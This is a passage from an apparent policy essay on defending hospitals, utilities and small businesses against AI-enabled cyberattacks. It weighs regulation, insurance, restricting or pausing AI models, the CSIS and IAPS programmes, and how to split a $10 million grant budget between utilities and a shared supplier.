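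Other rules apply to the organisations that use the technology. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still in progress in October 2026, covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. RUSI's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* (2026) reports that the bill, unlike the EU's equivalent rules, leaves out most of the public sector. A local council that holds a great deal of personal data could therefore remain outside the law. American health care has security goals that include multi-factor login, timely patching and a list of every device, but they are voluntary, according to *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) from ASPR, the US health department's emergency preparedness office.

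Insurers can impose requirements without waiting for a law. They can refuse to cover a clinic that lacks multi-factor login, or charge it more, and they can change their conditions when attackers change their methods. But they have to know whether the clinic is telling the truth about its security. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the policy of an American manufacturer hit by ransomware, arguing that the company had misstated its use of multi-factor login. The two sides agreed to cancel it. An organisation that fails to meet an insurer's conditions can therefore end up uninsured as well as poorly secured.

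All these requirements may fall hardest on small suppliers. Testing and paperwork that cost $100,000 would take 10% of revenue from a supplier with sales of $1 million, but 0.1% from one with $100 million. Some small suppliers would raise prices, and others might close or sell to larger rivals. More organisations would then depend on the same few suppliers, so one break-in could affect more of them. Exempting small suppliers avoids that cost but leaves their customers, who are often small themselves, with weaker products.

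Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) recommends combining legal duties with more technical help and financial incentives for small businesses. Who has to comply also matters, because a rule that makes every plumbing firm write a security policy gives thousands of businesses a little extra work. If email providers had to turn on two-step login instead, a few companies would have a lot of extra work, but plumbers' accounts would become safer without any paperwork on their part.

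### Can resilience keep pace?

The first three strategies all help society withstand attacks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They repeat Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier point that AI's effects depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change, and urge governments to reform institutions.

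People who favour restricting or pausing AI development can accept much of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If organisations change slowly, hospitals will also be slow to defend themselves, and criminals won't wait for them. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* (Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt) cites a British government estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, they would grow about sixteenfold in the 491 days it takes to make a critical update to hospital equipment. On this view, a government that relies on resilience alone needs the slowest organisations to adapt faster than attackers do.

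A sixteenfold rise in capability does not necessarily cause sixteen times the harm, because basic controls still stop many attacks. The argument for restriction is stronger for future models that could also defeat those controls.

How much time restriction could gain depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Released in June 2026, it performed about as well as closed models from November 2025 or February 2026, depending on the kind of task. That is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

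Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders perhaps 120 to 210 days before anyone can download a similar model. That is plenty of time for a browser maker, but less than half of what the average hospital device needs. Restriction mostly helps defenders who are already quick, unless someone uses the time to help the slow ones.

A pause in development could give late adopters more time, but only if it also covered the makers of open-weight models, who could otherwise catch up with the paused companies within months. A pause would also do nothing about models that criminals have already downloaded, and it would delay better defensive tools. Weak organisations that aren't using the existing tools, such as some hospitals, would probably lose little directly from that delay, but their software suppliers might have used a better model to protect them.

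Ee and Kraprayoon want to restrict the most dangerous capabilities and use the resulting delay to build resilience. They compare a delay without preparation to China's "zero COVID" policy. The policy kept the virus out for two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated and the available vaccines were less potent than Western ones. A wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

The disagreement with supporters of a pause is therefore largely about speed. A pause would look less necessary for this kind of harm if the 491-day average fell to a few weeks while attackers' models kept improving. But if the average had not changed after several years of grants and pilots, it would be hard to argue that resilience can keep up.

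### Two American programmes

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, relies more on law and public money in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy relies more on agreements with AI developers and shared technical standards.

| | CSIS | IAPS |
|---|---|---|
| Main means | Laws or incentives, public funding and purchasing rules | Negotiated access to models, standards and tests |
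| Approach to flaws | Monitor constantly and repair quickly | Fix the flaws that matter most, and find other protection where patching isn't feasible |
| Help for weak organisations | Money and expertise for small businesses, utilities and open-source projects | Grants, training and free government security services |
| Releasing new models | A 30-day government review first | Tighter access for more dangerous capabilities |

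CSIS proposes that the US government set a security baseline for software and, six months later, apply it to everything the government or its contractors buy. This could also help protect organisations that never deal with the government. For example, federal veterans' hospitals buy much of the same equipment as other hospitals, so a supplier that improved a product for them would probably sell the improved version to everyone. CSIS also expects small businesses to become safer as they move to cloud services, though their connections to those services would remain a weak point.

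The CSIS report also proposes a new research centre that would collect reports of breaches in a consistent form, remove the victims' names and publish trends every quarter. If those reports also recorded each victim's defences, researchers could check whether attackers were moving towards weaker organisations. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the report, and Google sells AI and cloud services. The advice to use more of them therefore deserves careful scrutiny, although many people without that connection give similar advice.

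Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt focus more on running costs. They estimate that Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. A utility that could monitor its network for $2,000 a month with a small model would pay $50,000 with Mythos, which few utilities could afford. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to negotiate access to cheaper models as well as the strongest ones.

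Their approach to patching also suits hospitals and utilities better than CSIS's ideal of constant, rapid repair, which is difficult where every restart interrupts a service. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt would have AI recommend measures other than patching, based on what attackers are actually doing. For instance, a hospital might disconnect an infusion pump from the office network if the manufacturer hasn't approved a patch.

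IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* adds support for organisations that can't manage alone, including free government services that look for intruders or scan for flaws. IAPS's approach is weaker than CSIS's at making people act. It depends more on their willingness, which may be lacking in a supplier that profits from selling insecure products or a board with more urgent uses for its money.

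### Fifty utilities or one supplier?

A government with $10 million to spend could give $200,000 each to 50 water utilities, or spend it all on improving the defences of one IT supplier that serves 2,000 small businesses. Ee and Kraprayoon's two approaches to triage lead to different choices here, because the supplier has more reach but an attack on a utility could have worse consequences.

If each of the 50 utilities has a 4% chance of a serious breach in a year, they would have two a year on average. Grants that halve this risk would prevent one. If each of the supplier's 2,000 small-business clients has a 2% chance, they would have 40 a year. If the supplier can protect only 60% of them, because the others run old systems, and prevents a quarter of the breaches among those it protects, it would prevent six.

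On these assumptions, the utilities are the better choice if a breach at a utility does more than six times as much harm as a breach at a small business. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Utility breaches prevented | Client breaches prevented | Utilities are better if their breaches are worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 6 | 6 |
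| The supplier would have made half the improvement anyway | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The money also halves a 1% chance that an intruder in the supplier's systems reaches 400 clients | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Only 10 of the utilities have staff who can use the money | 0.2 | 6 | 30 |

The utilities' ability to use the money matters most in this example. If most of them have nobody to run the tools, a grant would help little, and the government would do better to send engineers or choose the supplier.

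A factor of six may not be hard to reach. If a breach costs a small business $100,000, a breach at a utility has to cost more than $600,000. A water outage in a town of 50,000 people would cost that much at $12 per resident. But many breaches at a utility affect only its billing office. If one in ten interrupts the water supply and the others do no serious harm, the outage would have to cost $120 per resident.

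The calculation also adds up harms, but a government might reasonably care more about preventing one town from losing its water than about preventing many separate losses that businesses can insure against. The government should also consider what happens in the second year. The supplier can charge its clients for continued protection, while a utility whose grant has run out may let the new tools lapse.

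The government may be able to do both. If 30 of the 50 utilities use the same contractor for remote access, improving that contractor's defences could protect all 30 for much less than $6 million. The money left over could pay for engineers to visit the other 20.
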